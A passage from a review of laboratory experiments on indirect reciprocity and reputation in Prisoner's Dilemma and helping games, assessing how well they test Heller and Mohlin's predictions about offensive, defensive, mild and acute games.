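Heller and Mohlin cite several other experiments in which subjects defected more often against partners who had defected more in the past. This supports the general direction of their prediction, but many theories of reputation imply the same pattern.

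### Helping games and an offensive game

Most experiments with longer records use the helping game or a Prisoner's Dilemma with equal g and l. Heller and Mohlin summarise three of them: Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013), and Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016). Subjects who saw three to six past actions typically cooperated 50% to 75% of the time. They generally cooperated more when they saw more actions or also learned about the partner's past partners.

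In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman and colleagues found that subjects chose to look up how a partner's past recipients had behaved, and considered this when deciding whether to help.

Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out which rules could survive evolution in a helping game with such information. One rule is to help everyone except those who refused to help somebody helpful. Punishers are treated much the same under this rule as under Heller and Mohlin's reports of actions against cooperation. The model has 16 possible rules, and more than 75% of subjects used one of the four that the theory predicts, compared with about 25% if they had picked rules at random.

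Labels that excuse punishers can also help. Kamei and colleagues describe an experiment by Stahl (2013) in which labels like those Kandori had studied, shown as green for good and purple for bad, encouraged cooperation.

The evidence on offensive games comes from *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Gong and Yang, 2019). According to Heller and Mohlin, who cite a 2014 draft, g was 0.8 and l was 0.4. Subjects could see ten of a partner's past actions and what the partner had known about his opponent each time. They still cooperated only 30% to 50% of the time, less than in the helping games with shorter records.

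Heller and Mohlin regard this as consistent with their prediction, but the comparison is loose. The game is acute as well as offensive, so the large temptation to cheat could explain the low rate even if the difference between g and l played no role. The game was also finitely repeated, which weakens the incentive to protect a reputation near the end. Gong and Yang also found that most subjects used the information about a partner's history, taking into account whom he had defected on.

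### Predictions that remain untested

The next table classifies the payoffs in the four Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

| Experiment | g | l | g compared with l | Mild or acute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | 1 | 1 | Equal | On the boundary |
| Camera and Casari | 0.33 | 0.33 | Equal | Mild |
| Kamei and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.67 | Defensive | Mild |
| Gong and Yang | 0.8 | 0.4 | Offensive | Acute |

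None of these experiments varies l while holding everything else fixed, so none directly tests whether defensive games produce more cooperation among strangers. Comparing Kamei and colleagues' results with Gong and Yang's doesn't answer the question either, because the temptation to cheat and the information also differed. Helping games can't answer it because g and l are always equal in them.

The prediction about mild and acute games also remains open. When Heller and Mohlin wrote, they knew of no experiment in which subjects saw conflicts or action profiles. Kamei and colleagues have since shown subjects action profiles, but only in a mild game, where the theory predicts no harm from the extra detail.

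A sharper test would use a game that is both acute and defensive, such as one with g = 1.8 and l = 2. Heller and Mohlin's theory implies that subjects should cooperate less if they see action profiles than if they see only the partner's own actions. Few other theories would predict that more information reduces cooperation. An experimenter could also use this game to test whether cooperation recovers when subjects can't see what people did to defectors.

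Experiments should also test the effect of observing two actions instead of one. Existing experiments suggest that longer records help, but in theory the second action matters far more than later ones when cheating is tempting.

### Why laboratory groups differ from the model

Committed agents are common in the laboratory, whereas Heller and Mohlin assume they are extremely rare. Kamei and colleagues classify 16% to 22% of subjects as permanent defectors, and a third of Duffy and Ochs's subjects said they would never cooperate in a single encounter.

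With shares this large, the chance that a group has no permanent defector depends heavily on its size. If 16% of people always defect, about half of all groups of four contain no such person. If one third always defect, only about 0.3% of groups of 14 contain none. Small groups may cooperate more than large ones partly because more of them happened to have no permanent defector.

Laboratory games also start on a known date and show players only recent actions, so they are closer to Heller and Mohlin's conventional model. That model rules out full but not partial cooperation in offensive games, so a cooperation rate of 30% to 50% in Gong and Yang's game doesn't contradict the theory.

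Subjects care about fairness, too. In Camera and Casari's experiment, they could pay 5 points to fine a partner 10, though they couldn't identify that partner later. A purely selfish player would never do this, but cooperators whose partner had just defected did it 58% of the time. Those who paid for a fine cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who didn't, so subjects seem to have used fines instead of further defections.

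Such motives can change which kind of game people are playing. Suppose a subject dislikes unequal outcomes, and each point of difference between the two payoffs feels like a loss of 0.1 points. In Gong and Yang's game, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2.2 points more than the victim. Cheating a cooperator then feels like a gain of 0.8 − 0.22 = 0.58 points, while avoiding being cheated feels like a gain of 0.4 + 0.22 = 0.62 points. Because the second gain is larger, the game is defensive for this subject, even though it is offensive in money terms.

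Any weight above about 0.09 has this effect. With g = 0.8 and l = 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 0.18, so an experiment with those payoffs would be a safer test of behavior in offensive games.
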